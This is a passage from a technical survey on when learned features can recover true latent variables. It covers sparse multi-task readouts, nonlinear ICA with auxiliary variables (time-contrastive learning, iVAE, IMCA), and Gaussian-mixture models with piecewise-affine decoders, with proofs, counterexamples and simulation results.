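Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of artificial images that vary in six factors, such as object colour and size. Each task had 50 examples, and its label was a randomly weighted sum of about half the factors, plus noise. With a sparsity penalty, the MCC between features and factors was 0.99 for uncorrelated factors and 0.96 for factors with a correlation setting of 0.9. Without a penalty, the MCC for uncorrelated factors was 0.63. When every task used all six factors, the sparsity penalty did worse than a penalty on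 squared weights.

### How many tasks are enough

The argument doesn't need the theorem's infinite supply of tasks. Suppose there are three features and nine tasks, three for each pair of features, with positive weights that are never proportional for two tasks on the same pair. Each original feature has weight zero in three tasks. A mixed feature can have weight zero in at most one task per pair, because weight zero in two would force its column of A to have a single nonzero entry. It also can't have weight zero in one task from every pair, because the weight vectors of those three tasks are linearly independent. A mixed feature therefore has weight zero in at most two tasks, so mixing raises the total number of nonzero weights from 18 to at least 19. With only two tasks per pair, a mixed feature can have as few nonzero weights as an original one.

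For larger networks, Spielman, Wang and Wright solved an equivalent problem in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012), where they factor a matrix into an unknown invertible matrix and an unknown sparse one. Here the sparse matrix contains the readout weights. If the weights are random and each is nonzero with a small enough probability, then with high probability a constant times n log n tasks are enough to determine both factors up to permutation and scaling. This result only rules out alternative factorisations in which no feature is used in more tasks than the most common feature of the true factorisation.

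The theorem in *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) concerns the map from latents to data. It directly assumes that any mixing of the latents gives this map's Jacobian strictly more nonzero entries.

### Whether a sparsity penalty finds the sparsest readouts

The number of nonzero weights is hard to minimise because it jumps when a weight reaches zero. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore use the usual penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm), or the sum of the column lengths when W has several rows. They also fix each feature's variance, since training could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small by enlarging the features and shrinking the weights. Their theorem does not cover this penalty, and training with it does not always reach the sparsest solution.

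Minimising the L1 norm can give different features from minimising the number of nonzero weights. Suppose two uncorrelated features with variance 1 serve seven tasks, with weights (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (4, 4), (4, 3) and (3, 4). These contain 10 nonzero weights, and any mixing needs more, because each original feature has weight zero in two tasks and a mixed one in at most one. But rotating the features by 45 degrees reduces the L1 norm from 28 to 25.5, while raising the number of nonzero weights to 13. A network that minimised the L1 norm would therefore learn mixed features.

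The result also depends on whether the feature extractor's loss includes the penalty. In one version of the method, the feature extractor minimises the prediction error plus the penalty, so its loss would be lower for the rotated features. In the main version, each readout minimises the error plus the penalty, but the feature extractor minimises the error alone. If the learned features are uncorrelated and the penalty strength λ is small, the penalty shrinks every nonzero weight by λ, and each shrunken weight adds λ²/2 to half the mean squared error. The feature extractor's loss then increases with the number of nonzero weights, so it is lower for the original features than for the rotated ones.

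This calculation breaks down when the learned features are correlated, and fixing their variances does not prevent this. At a correlation of 0.5, two positive weights together add only 4/3 as much error as one weight, instead of twice as much as they would without correlation. Correlated mixtures can then do better than the true features if most tasks combine the true features in similar proportions. In the experiments on 3D Shapes, the two versions gave very similar results.

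Factor analysis, which explains many observed variables by a few unobserved factors, has the same difficulty. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, give an example with seven variables and two factors in which minimising the L1 norm produces fewer zeros than the true weights have. Minimising the sum of the square roots of the weights' absolute values recovers the true weights but is harder to compute. They prove that the L1 norm works when each variable depends on at most one factor, and in most of their simulations its results were similar to the alternatives'.

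Spielman and colleagues show that the sparsest factorisation is unique even when each task uses a small constant fraction of the n features. Their L1 algorithm provably finds it when each task uses up to about √n features, but algorithms of this type fail above about √(n log n). Some recent theorems still use the exact count of nonzero entries in their assumptions. For example, *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) requires the Jacobian of the learned map from latents to data to have no more nonzero entries than the true Jacobian.

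The penalty's strength is also hard to choose. Lachapelle and colleagues obtained the MCCs of 0.99 and 0.96 with the best strength they tried. They note that held-out error cannot identify this strength, because mixed features can predict equally well.

### Network capacity and sparse latents

*Complete or Sparse*, the 2026 paper discussed above for its result on nonnegative features, gives two ways to identify individual latents, neither of which uses sparse readouts. Zhou and Klindt assume that the label probabilities are a softmax of W*z, where z contains n latents. The model's effective complexity r is the rank of W* after the average label vector is subtracted from every row.

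If the last hidden layer has at least r neurons, every optimal network computes Az, where A has rank r, plus a part that does not affect the predictions. This is the softmax theorem with the true process as the second network. The paper's theorem also equates the learned label vectors, multiplied by A, with W*, but this holds only if the learned vectors are centred too, because label vectors are determined only up to a shift.

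With fewer than r neurons, the best features are generally not a linear function of the latents. If they were, some nonzero latent vectors would have features equal to zero, and the network would give every label the same probability at those points. The network could be optimal at all of them only if its label vectors were all equal. But then it would give every label the same probability for every input, and a small change to the weights would improve it.

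Zhou and Klindt call this "non-identifiability", but the term here refers only to the recovery of latents. Two such networks with the same label probabilities still have linearly related features if they meet the diversity condition.

They tested the threshold with eight latents, 64 classes and encoders with 2 to 10 outputs. With fewer than eight outputs, an encoder with three hidden layers matched the true probabilities better than a linear one for all three latent distributions they tried. With eight or more, both encoders matched the probabilities almost exactly.

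The first way to identify individual latents combines nonnegative features with the least possible activity, and it requires exactly n neurons and r = n. Further simulations suggest that its assumption of independent, exponential latents within each class is stronger than necessary. The MCC was 0.968 when the latents had a correlation setting of 0.5 and 0.990 when they followed a gamma distribution, but only 0.668 when they followed a log-normal distribution.

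The second route allows more latents than neurons. It assumes that the labels depend on z only through r measurements A*z, that at most k latents are nonzero for any input, and that every 2k columns of A* are linearly independent. Two different latent vectors then differ in at most 2k entries, so they cannot have the same measurements. The learned matrix A maps exactly the same vectors to zero as A* does, so the learned features also distinguish all the allowed latent vectors. Anyone who knew A could recover z from these features as the only solution with at most k nonzero entries.

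The neurons remain mixed, and the latents appear only after this extra decoding step. In practice A is also unknown, but *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that enough sparse samples determine both A and the latents up to permutation and scaling.

Zhou and Klindt tested this approach with 16 latents, eight neurons and 64 classes. With one, two or three active latents per input, an L1 method given A recovered the latents almost perfectly. Ordinary linear regression explained only about half their variance, as expected from eight measurements of 16 latents. When the L1 method also had to learn A, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active latent and fell as more became active.

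The encoder in this test was linear and received the latents directly, so the test does not show that a deep network would learn a linear function of them. The paper also says that the L1 method is guaranteed to succeed when 2k ≤ 8, but for a typical random matrix, that condition guarantees only that the sparsest solution is unique. The L1 method needs a stronger condition, as it does for readouts.

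They also found that more interpretable neurons had closer counterparts in all 12 ordered pairs of four image networks. The pattern was weaker in three language models. For two macaques, the correlations between interpretability and match quality were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant. Since nobody knows the true latents in these systems, the comparison is only indirect evidence for the theorems.

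### What the different restrictions require

| Restriction | Requirements on the data | Requirements on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse readouts | Many tasks, some of which use feature i but not j, for every i and j | The fewest possible readout weights |
| Nonnegative features | At least n + 1 diverse values of y | Features that take every combination of nonnegative values |
| Features paired with their squares | At least 2n + 1 diverse values of y | An energy that includes the squares |
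| Nonnegative features with least activity | Independent, exponential latents within each class | Exactly n nonnegative features, with the least activity for their variance |
| Sparse latents | At most k active latents per input | At least r neurons, followed by sparse decoding |

Sparse readouts allow features to be negative, correlated or limited to a narrow range, any of which can make the nonnegative route fail. But they need more tasks than the nonnegative route needs labels, and each task must actually depend on only a few features. Squared features need neither sparsity nor a full range of values, but the data must vary enough to separate each feature from its square.

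*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) also trains one network on many tasks, but restricts the features instead of the readouts. It divides the units into groups in which only one unit can be active at a time. When the latents are categories, such as shape or colour, the network recovers each one up to the order of the latents and of the categories within each latent.

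## Nonlinear ICA with an observed auxiliary variable

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a mixture of independent latent variables, called sources, and tries to undo the mixing. For example, several microphones in a room each record a different mixture of the same speakers' voices. Independence is almost enough to recover the sources when the mixing is linear, but far from enough when it is nonlinear. Since 2016, researchers have proved that sources can be recovered from nonlinear mixtures with the help of an observed auxiliary variable, such as a label or a time segment, that changes the distribution of the sources.

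### Linear mixtures

In linear ICA, the data are x = Bz + μ, where z contains the independent sources, and the matrix B and vector μ are unknown. Forré (2026) points out in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that some ambiguity is unavoidable. One can reorder, rescale or shift the sources and then adjust B and μ so that the data stay the same. There is no other ambiguity if B is square and invertible, no source is constant, and at most one source is Gaussian.

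To see why, suppose a new set of independent sources explains the same data as the old set. Apart from a shift, each new source is then a weighted sum of the old ones. Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both must be Gaussian. So each non-Gaussian source contributes to only one new source. If a single old source is Gaussian, it can't contribute to two new sources either, because it would be the only source they share and would make them dependent. Each old source therefore contributes to exactly one new source, and the two sets differ only in order, scale and shift.

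For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent coin flips with values 1 and −1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. These are uncorrelated, but whenever one is √2 or −√2, the other is 0, so they are not independent. Standard normal sources would stay independent, so no amount of data could reveal the rotation.

### Many independent solutions for a nonlinear mixture

Now suppose x = G(z), where G is an unknown invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that such data always have many independent solutions. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, compare their construction to the Gram–Schmidt procedure, because it handles one variable at a time:

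1. Replace x₁ by its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. The result is uniformly distributed.
2. Replace x₂ by its percentile among the cases that have the same x₁. This is uniform for every value of x₁, so it is independent of the first variable.
3. Replace x₃ by its percentile among the cases that have the same x₁ and x₂, and so on.

The resulting variables are independent, and together they determine x. One can also convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal variable. The construction works for any data with a density, whether or not it came from independent sources. The first new variable depends only on x₁, so starting from a different variable gives a different solution. This method lets any observed variable count as a source, which Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues call absurd.

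Suppose the true sources are two independent waiting times, z₁ and z₂, both exponentially distributed with a mean of one minute, and the construction starts from their total. If the total is 4 minutes, the first wait is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, so its percentile is its share of the total, z₁/(z₁ + z₂). This share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the total is, so the share and the total are independent. Together they contain the same information as the two waits, since a total of 4 and a share of 0.25 mean waits of 1 and 3 minutes. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the sources are the two waits or the total and the share.

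Knowing the exact distribution of the sources doesn't help identify them. One can convert each source to a standard normal variable, rotate the resulting vector and convert back. The new sources have the same distribution as the old ones, but each new source depends on several old ones.

### Learning from differences between time segments

Suppose someone records the two waits on two days. Both waits have a rate of 1 per minute on the first day, and the rates are 2 and 1 on the second. The waits are independent on both days. But on the second day, the joint density of the total s and the share w is proportional to s·exp(−s(1 + w)), which does not split into a factor for s and a factor for w, and long totals tend to have small shares. Requiring the sources to be independent on each day therefore rules out the total and the share as the sources.

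The second day is useful only because the two rates change differently. If both had doubled, the total and the share would still be independent. The need for the rates to change differently is the diversity condition, applied here to the distributions of the sources.

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) turned this idea into the first general identifiability theorem for nonlinear ICA. Its method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a time series into segments and trains a classifier to predict which segment each data point comes from. The features f(x) are the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer. In segment τ, each source z_i has a density proportional to exp(λ_i(τ) q(z_i)), where q is the same function in every segment. For example, if q(z) = −z²/2, the sources are normal with mean 0 and variance 1/λ_i(τ).

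For segments of equal length, the log-odds of an optimal classifier equal the difference between two log-densities. With segment 1 as the reference, this gives

w_τ·f(x) + b_τ = log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σ_i (λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1)) q(z_i) + constant,

where w_τ and b_τ are the classifier's weights and bias for segment τ. The Jacobian of the mixing function affects both densities equally, so it cancels. If there are as many features as sources and the vectors of differences λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1) span all n dimensions, then the vector of values q(z_i) equals A f(x) + d for an invertible matrix A. This is the theorem about softmax classifiers, with the true process as one of the two networks.

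Hyvärinen and Morioka apply linear ICA to the features to remove A. They argue that the values q(z_i) are independent, and that they are non-Gaussian because q must be bounded above for the density to be finite. But the sources are independent only within each segment. If two sources tend to have large variances in the same segments, their squares are correlated in the pooled data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues object that this step needs very many segments with suitably random distributions. In principle, one could instead run linear ICA on a single long segment, since A is the same in every segment.

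Squaring also loses the sign of each source, but one can in principle recover it from the data. The inputs with z_i = 0 form a surface that divides the data space in two, so one can assign plus to one side and minus to the other. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this may be very difficult in practice.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of a decoder, which turns latents into data, and an encoder, which estimates the latents from the data. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. In an ordinary VAE the latents always have the same distribution, usually standard normal, so a rotation of the latents goes unnoticed. The identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues lets their distribution depend on an auxiliary variable y:

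x = G(z) + noise, p(z|y) = Π_i Q_i(z_i) exp(T_i(z_i)·λ_i(y)) / Z_i(y).

Here T_i(z_i) is a vector of k functions of the latent, called its sufficient statistics, and λ_i(y) contains their coefficients. Q_i is a factor that does not depend on y. As in the energy-based model, a normal latent whose mean and variance both depend on y has T(z) = (z, z²), and an exponential latent has T(z) = z.

The theorem makes four assumptions. First, different values of z never give the same G(z). Second, the Fourier transform of the noise density is nonzero almost everywhere, as it is for normal noise. Third, the statistics of each latent are differentiable, and no combination of them is constant on an interval. Fourth, there are nk + 1 values of y such that subtracting the vector λ(y) at one of them from the vectors at the other nk gives linearly independent differences. For five normal latents whose means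 and variances both vary, the theorem needs 11 values of y.

The published paper also claimed the result for discrete data, but a later correction withdrew that claim. A continuous latent can't be an invertible function of a discrete observation, so the first assumption fails.

### From equal distributions to separate latents

Suppose two iVAE models, one with latents z and the other with latents u, give the same density p(x|y) for every x and y. The proof shows that each entry of u depends on only one entry of z.

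1. **Remove the noise.** Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of a density by that of the noise. Both models have the same noise distribution, so dividing by its transform shows that their noise-free densities are also equal. The argument would not work if each model could choose its own noise.

2. **Change variables.** The density of G(z) is the density of z times the absolute determinant of the Jacobian J of the inverse of G. (If x has more coordinates than z, a similar volume factor replaces the determinant.) Therefore

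   log p(x|y) = T(z)·λ(y) + log Q(z) + log|det J(x)| − log Z(y),

   where Q and Z are the products of the Q_i and Z_i. Only the first term depends on both x and y.

3. **Subtract.** Write this equation for y₀ and for nk other values, and subtract the first from the others. The terms in x alone cancel, and the diversity condition lets us solve for T(z), as in the energy-based model:

   T(z) = A S(u) + c.

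   The entries of T(z) vary in all nk directions, so A is invertible.

4. **Differentiate twice.** Treat u as a function of z. Since A is invertible, each entry of S(u) is a constant plus a sum of functions of single latents z_i. Its derivative with respect to two different latents, z_s and z_t, is therefore zero. For statistic b of the latent u_a, the chain rule gives

   S′_ab(u_a) ∂_s∂_t u_a + S″_ab(u_a) (∂_s u_a)(∂_t u_a) = 0.

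5. **Use two statistics.** If k is at least 2, there are two such equations for the same two unknowns, ∂_s∂_t u_a and (∂_s u_a)(∂_t u_a). Their only solution is zero unless the determinant S′_a1 S″_a2 − S′_a2 S″_a1 vanishes. If it vanished throughout an interval, the ratio of S′_a2 to S′_a1 would be constant on part of it, and a combination of the two statistics would then be constant there, which the assumptions exclude. By continuity, the product (∂_s u_a)(∂_t u_a) is zero everywhere.

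6. **Match the latents.** Each row of the Jacobian of u now has at most one nonzero entry. The Jacobian is invertible and continuous, so each row has exactly one, and it cannot jump to a different column. Each u_a is therefore a function of a single z_i, and different u_a depend on different z_i.

For normal latents, the fifth step uses the statistics u_a and u_a². The first gives ∂_s∂_t u_a = 0. The second gives 2u_a ∂_s∂_t u_a + 2(∂_s u_a)(∂_t u_a) = 0, which then reduces to (∂_s u_a)(∂_t u_a) = 0.

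### What the theorem recovers

The matrix A now splits into one k × k block for each latent. If u_a is the partner of z_i, then T_i(z_i) = A_i S_a(u_a) + c_i. In general, this determines each latent only up to its own invertible, possibly nonlinear function. This is weaker than permutation-and-scaling equivalence, because a nonlinear function can map equal distances along a latent to unequal ones.

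No proof could give a stronger result while the statistics remain free. If we replace a normal latent z with u = e^z and have the decoder first take the logarithm of u, the data are unchanged. The new latent is log-normal with statistics log u and (log u)², so the new model belongs to the same family.

If both models must have normal latents with varying means and variances, the only ambiguity left in each latent is a scale and a shift. Both z and z² are then affine functions of u and u², so z = au + c by the argument used for squared features in the energy-based model. In practice, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues use normal latents or latents from similar distributions with an adjustable centre and width.

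Other distributions can leave even less undetermined. For a gamma distribution with both parameters varying, the statistics are log z and z. Substituting z = au + c with c nonzero would turn log z into log(au + c), which is not a linear combination of log u, u and a constant, so only the scale is undetermined.

### Latents with a single statistic

If each latent has only one statistic, step 4 gives one equation for two unknowns, and whether the latents separate depends on the statistic. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues prove that they still separate if the statistic is not monotonic, meaning it increases in some places and decreases in others. An example is z², the statistic of a normal latent with mean 0 and varying variance.

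The published proof treats every extremum as a minimum, which isn't always possible when the entries of A have different signs. For z², a short calculation avoids the problem. The affine relation gives z_i² = Σ_a A_ia u_a² + c_i. Now treat z_i as a function of u and differentiate with respect to u_a:

z_i ∂z_i/∂u_a = A_ia u_a.

Suppose both A_i1 and A_i2 were nonzero. Wherever u₁ = 0 and u₂ ≠ 0, the equation for u₂ shows that z_i is nonzero, so the equation for u₁ gives ∂z_i/∂u₁ = 0. Likewise, ∂z_i/∂u₂ = 0 wherever u₂ = 0 and u₁ ≠ 0. By continuity, both derivatives are zero at u = 0. The derivatives with respect to the other latents are zero there for the same reason. But then the Jacobian would have a row of zeros, which is impossible for an invertible map with a differentiable inverse. So z_i² depends on a single u_a², and z_i is a multiple of that u_a.

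A monotonic statistic can leave the latents mixed, as with the fixed-variance normal features in the energy-based model. Suppose two independent normal latents always have variance 1, and their means in three segments are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Rotating the latents clockwise by 45 degrees moves the means to (0, 0), (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41). The rotated latents are still independent with variance 1 in every segment. If the decoder first undoes the rotation, the data have the same distribution as before. Fixed but unequal variances would not prevent this mixing, because one can rescale the latents to variance 1 before rotating them.

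Variances that change across segments rule out the rotation. If the latents in the second segment had variances 4 and 1, the rotated latents would have a covariance of −1.5, but the model assumes that latents are independent.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues list exponential latents as another case in which mixing remains, but their proof does not cover it because it rotates the latents, which would make some of the nonnegative latents negative. If both models use the latents themselves as the statistic, then z = Au + c, and both z and u fill the nonnegative orthant. A is therefore a scaled permutation matrix, by the same orthant argument as for the energy-based model. So the two waiting times are identifiable if their rates vary in enough directions, even though their statistic is monotonic.

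### Latents that depend on one another

The ICE-BeeM paper by Khemakhem and colleagues drops the assumption that the latents are independent given y. It calls the resulting model independently modulated component analysis (IMCA). The density of the latents is

p(z|y) = μ(z) exp(Σ_i T_i(z_i)·λ_i(y) − Γ(y)),

where Γ(y) normalises the density. The factor μ(z) can contain any dependence between the latents, provided that it is the same for every y. Only the other factor changes with y, and it treats each latent separately.

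For example, let μ(z) = exp(−z₁² − z₁z₂ − z₂²). The density is proportional to μ(z) in one segment and to μ(z) exp(−z₁²) in another. The latents have a correlation of −0.5 in the first segment and −0.35 in the second, so they are dependent in both. But the two log-densities differ only by z₁² and a constant, because the z₁z₂ term cancels.

The iVAE proof works for the same reason. In step 2, log μ(z) replaces log Q(z), and it cancels in step 3 because it does not depend on y. None of the later steps uses independence. But the dependence between latents must be the same in every segment. If the coefficient of z₁z₂ also varied with the segment, this term would not cancel in the subtraction, and the remaining statistics would no longer each depend on a single latent.

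IMCA also removes a limitation of time-contrastive learning, because the shared factor never appears in a classifier's log-odds. The ICE-BeeM paper argues that time-contrastive learning and related methods can also estimate the IMCA model. But a final linear ICA step would not be valid, because the latents can be dependent within every segment.

### Fitting the energy-based model to recover the latents

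Khemakhem and colleagues fit IMCA data with their conditional energy-based model. They pass each feature f_i(x) through an output function H_i, such as H_i(t) = (t, t²), and use the energy H(f(x))·g(y). The functions H_i serve as the sufficient statistics, and each must have as many outputs as its corresponding latent has statistics.

If the fitted density equals the true one, subtracting at different values of y gives H(f(x)) = A T(z) + b. The derivative argument then shows that each H_i(f_i(x)) is an affine function of the statistics of a single latent. So the energy-based model recovers the latents without a decoder or a formula for μ.

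However, the fitted density usually can't equal the true one. The true log-density contains log μ(z) and the logarithm of the Jacobian determinant, which depend on x but not on y, and the energy has no separate term for them. At any fixed y, the energy is a weighted sum of the entries of H(f(x)), which are affine in T(z). The densities can therefore match only if the two missing terms add up to an affine function of T(z). In the example above, T(z) is (z₁², z₂²) and log μ(z) contains z₁z₂, so with a linear mixture the model can't fit the data.

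The free term f₀(x) that helped with universal approximation solves this problem too, and the theorem's conclusion still follows.

### Simulations

In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues compared the energy-based model with iVAE and time-contrastive learning on artificial data. They generated the data from five normal latents whose variances changed across eight segments. With one statistic per latent, the diversity condition requires six segments, so eight are enough, but they would not be if the means varied as well. A random LeakyReLU network with slope 0.1 and either two or four layers mixed the latents. Every layer had five units, which made the network invertible.

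When the latents were independent within each segment, the three methods had similar MCCs, and all did worse with four layers than with two. The theorems hold for any depth, so this decline comes from the difficulty of training. In a second set of simulations, where the latents also shared a fixed dependence through μ, the energy-based model did better than the other two, especially with four layers.

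Khemakhem and colleagues attribute the advantage to the other methods' assumption of independent latents. That explanation fits iVAE, whose latents are independent given the segment, but it fits time-contrastive learning less well, since they argue in their appendix that such methods can handle this dependence. Network size may also have contributed. The energy-based model had hidden layers of 32 units and one more layer than the mixing network, while iVAE had three layers with hidden widths of 10. The energy-based model also had no free term f₀(x), so it could only approximate the true densities.

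The earlier iVAE paper tested five latents with 40 segments of 1,000 points each. iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while three kinds of VAE without an auxiliary variable recovered the latents poorly. Another theorem in the paper guarantees recovery with unlimited data if the encoder can represent the exact distribution of the latents given x and y. The encoder in the simulations generally could not, because it treated the latents as independent and normal given the data, and with a nonlinear decoder they are usually neither. The high MCC shows that the approximation was good enough in these simulations, where the noise was small.

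Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues also applied iVAE and time-contrastive learning to brain scans of one person on 84 days, treating each day as a segment. They used the recovered latents to infer which of six brain regions influence which others, and compared the results with known anatomy. Both methods produced some connections that the anatomy rules out, but only those from iVAE could be indirect effects through a third region. The true latents are unknown, so this is weak evidence that iVAE recovered them better.

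### Limited data

With limited data, a method can do well at its training task and still fail to separate the latents. In one simulation by Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, the second observed variable was the second latent, whose mean changed strongly from segment to segment. The classifier in time-contrastive learning could identify most segments from that variable alone, so it reached high accuracy without separating the latents. iVAE, which has to model the whole distribution, recovered them. With unlimited data, the classifier would also have to use the first observed variable, because even slightly more accurate probabilities reduce the loss.

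The amount of data needed also depends on how differently the latents' distributions change across segments. Suppose two normal latents have mean 0 and inverse variances of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 2.1) in three segments. The second and third segments differ from the first by (1, 1) and (1, 1.1). These differences are linearly independent, so the theorem applies, but the matrix L with these rows has an inverse with rows (11, −10) and (−10, 10). If the estimated differences in log-density are wrong by 0.01 and −0.01, the recovered statistics are wrong by 0.21 and −0.20. If the third segment had inverse variances (1, 2) instead, the same estimation errors would make the recovered statistics wrong by at most 0.02.

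The first case would be hard even if the latents could be observed directly. With 1,000 independent points, the standard error of an estimated variance is about 4.5% of its value, almost as large as the 5% difference between inverse variances of 2 and 2.1, which is all that distinguishes the two latents. Cutting the same recording into shorter segments gives more values of y but makes each estimate less precise. With 250 points per segment, the standard error rises to about 9%.

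## Piecewise-affine decoders with Gaussian-mixture latents and no labels

The nonlinear ICA theorems in the previous section need an observed label or time segment for every data point. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) removes that requirement by restricting the latents and the decoder instead. The latents follow a Gaussian mixture, so each latent vector comes from one of several normal distributions, called components, but the component is not observed. The decoder is piecewise affine, like any ReLU or LeakyReLU network. The data alone then determine the distribution of the latents up to an affine map and, under stronger conditions, also the decoder.

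The model is x = G(z) + noise, where z has n coordinates and x has at least n. The number of mixture components and the size of the network can be unknown, and the latents can be correlated, even within a component. The theorems describe how this model can differ from a second model, with decoder G′ and latents u, that gives the same distribution of x.

As in the iVAE proof, removing the noise requires knowing its distribution. Suppose the decoder is the identity and the latents have two components with variances 1 and 4. With noise of variance 1, the data have components with variances 2 and 5. Latent variances of 1.5 and 4.5 with noise of variance 0.5 give the same data distribution. An affine map multiplies both latent variances by the same factor, so it cannot change their ratio from 4 to 3. With the noise removed, the model is x = G(z).

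These results are consistent with Hyvärinen and Pajunen's finding that a nonlinear mixture can be separated into independent components in many ways, because their construction generally needs decoders that are not piecewise affine.

### Three conditions on the decoder

A preimage of a data point x is a latent vector that the decoder maps to x. Kivva and colleagues prove different results depending on how many preimages the data points have.

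| Condition on G | Meaning | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly injective | In some small ball, every possible data point has one preimage, and points with infinitely many preimages have zero volume | The distribution of z, up to an affine map |
| Observably injective and continuous | Almost every possible data point has one preimage | Also G, up to an affine map that may differ between separate parts of the latent space |
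| Injective and continuous | Every possible data point has one preimage | Also G, up to a single affine map |

With one latent, LeakyReLU satisfies all three conditions. ReLU satisfies the first two, because 0 is the only output with more than one preimage. The function |z| satisfies none of them, and the latents are not identifiable. Kivva and colleagues compare two equally weighted mixtures of three normal distributions with the same variance. The means are −2, −1 and 3 in the first and −2, 1 and 3 in the second. The distribution of |z| is the same for both, but no affine map turns one set of means into the other, because the gaps between means are 1 and 4 in the first and 3 and 2 in the second.

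A LeakyReLU decoder is injective if its layers never get narrower and its weight matrices have full rank, since every layer is then injective. A ReLU network whose layers never get narrower may not be observably injective even if its range has n dimensions, contrary to a claim in an appendix by Kivva and colleagues. For example, let r be the ReLU function, and let the first layer compute r(z) and r(−z). Let the second layer apply r to r(z) + r(−z) and to −r(z) − 2r(−z). The second expression is never positive, so the outputs are |z| and 0. Both weight matrices have full rank, and every large output still has two preimages after small changes to the weights. One therefore has to check each ReLU decoder individually.

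### Reading the latent distribution from a small region

Suppose z is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and variance 1, and the decoder is a LeakyReLU with slope 0.5. Where x is positive, x equals z, so its density is

½φ(x + 2) + ½φ(x − 2),

where φ is the standard normal density. The formula describes the data only for positive x, but it makes sense for every x, and extending it to the whole line gives the density of z. Where x is negative, x equals 0.5z, and extending the formula from there gives the density of 0.5z. Either half of the data therefore determines the latent distribution up to an affine map.

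The general proof has four steps.

1. **Find a region where both decoders are simple.** Choose a small ball of data points in which each point has one preimage under G and one under G′, and in which both decoders are affine. If x has more coordinates than z, the data points in this ball lie on an n-dimensional flat surface, which is the same for both models.

2. **Write down the density.** In this region, the density of x is that of Az + b for some matrix A and vector b. An affine map turns a normal distribution into another normal distribution, so this is a Gaussian mixture. The second model gives a mixture A′u + b′ with the same density in the region.

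3. **Extend the equality.** Gaussian densities are analytic, and so are their sums. Two analytic functions that agree on a small ball agree everywhere, so Az + b and A′u + b′ have the same density everywhere.

4. **Match the components.** Two finite Gaussian mixtures with the same density have the same components and weights. So u has the same distribution as an affine function of z, and each component of one model corresponds to a component of the other.

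The last step uses the fact that different Gaussian densities are linearly independent. In one dimension, suppose a linear combination of them is zero everywhere. As x grows, the density with the largest variance shrinks most slowly, or, if several share that variance, the one among them with the largest mean. Dividing the combination by this density makes every other term go to zero as x grows, so this density's coefficient must be zero. Repeating the argument for the remaining densities shows that every coefficient is zero. In higher dimensions, the same argument works along almost any line through the origin, because the logarithms of different Gaussian densities differ by more than a constant there.

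The first step needs a further argument, because weak injectivity guarantees a suitable ball for each decoder but not one that suits both. Kivva and colleagues show that the number of preimages of a typical point can be computed from the data distribution. They extend the formula for the density near that point to the whole space and integrate it. Each preimage contributes one complete Gaussian mixture, whose integral is 1, so the total is the number of preimages. For example, if x = |z| and z is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the density for positive x is φ(x − 1) + φ(x + 1), which integrates to 2 over the whole line. Since both models have the same data distribution, almost every point with one preimage under G also has one under G′.

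The argument works with an arbitrarily small region, but it requires knowing the density there exactly. In the LeakyReLU example, only 2.3% of the component with mean −2 falls on the positive side. If its mean were −5, only about one data point in seven million would be a positive value from that component. A practical method would have to use data from both sides.

### Two different decoders for the same latents

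Weak injectivity fixes the latents' distribution but not the decoder. Kivva and colleagues show this with the same equal mixture, with means −2 and 2 and variance 1, and two continuous decoders:

| Range of z | G(z) | G′(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Below −4 | (z + 4)/5 | (z + 4)/5 |
| −4 to −2 | z + 4 | −z − 4 |
| −2 to 2 | −z | z |
| 2 to 4 | z − 4 | 4 − z |
| Above 4 | z − 4 | z − 4 |

Both decoders are weakly injective, because data points above 2 or below −2 have only one preimage. Each typical point between −2 and 2 has three. The preimages of x = 1 are −3, −1 and 5 under G, and 1, 3 and 5 under G′. The latent density is symmetric about 0, so −3 and 3 are equally likely, as are −1 and 1. The slopes at these points are all 1 or −1, so x = 1 has the same density in both models. The two densities also match at every other x. But an affine change of z preserves the number of values at which the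 slope changes, so it cannot turn G, which has three, into G′, which has four.

### Why a continuous, injective decoder is determined

If both decoders are continuous and injective, they must also agree up to an affine map. The previous theorem gives an invertible affine map h such that h(z) has the same distribution as u. For each latent vector z, let S(z) = h⁻¹(u), where u is the latent vector for which G′(u) = G(z). Then S is continuous, injective and piecewise affine, and S(z) has the same distribution as z. Since G(z) = G′(h(S(z))), it remains to show that S is affine.

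1. On each of its pieces, S follows an affine rule. The density of z agrees on a small ball with the density that this rule produces, so the two agree everywhere. Each rule, applied to the whole space, therefore preserves the mixture.

2. Take two neighbouring pieces with rules S₁ and S₂, and let T be S₂ followed by the inverse of S₁. T also preserves the mixture. Since S is continuous, the two rules agree on the hyperplane between the pieces, so T leaves every point of that hyperplane in place.

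3. T permutes the components, so repeating it often enough maps some component to itself. T must therefore preserve volume, which means that it also preserves each point's distance from the hyperplane.

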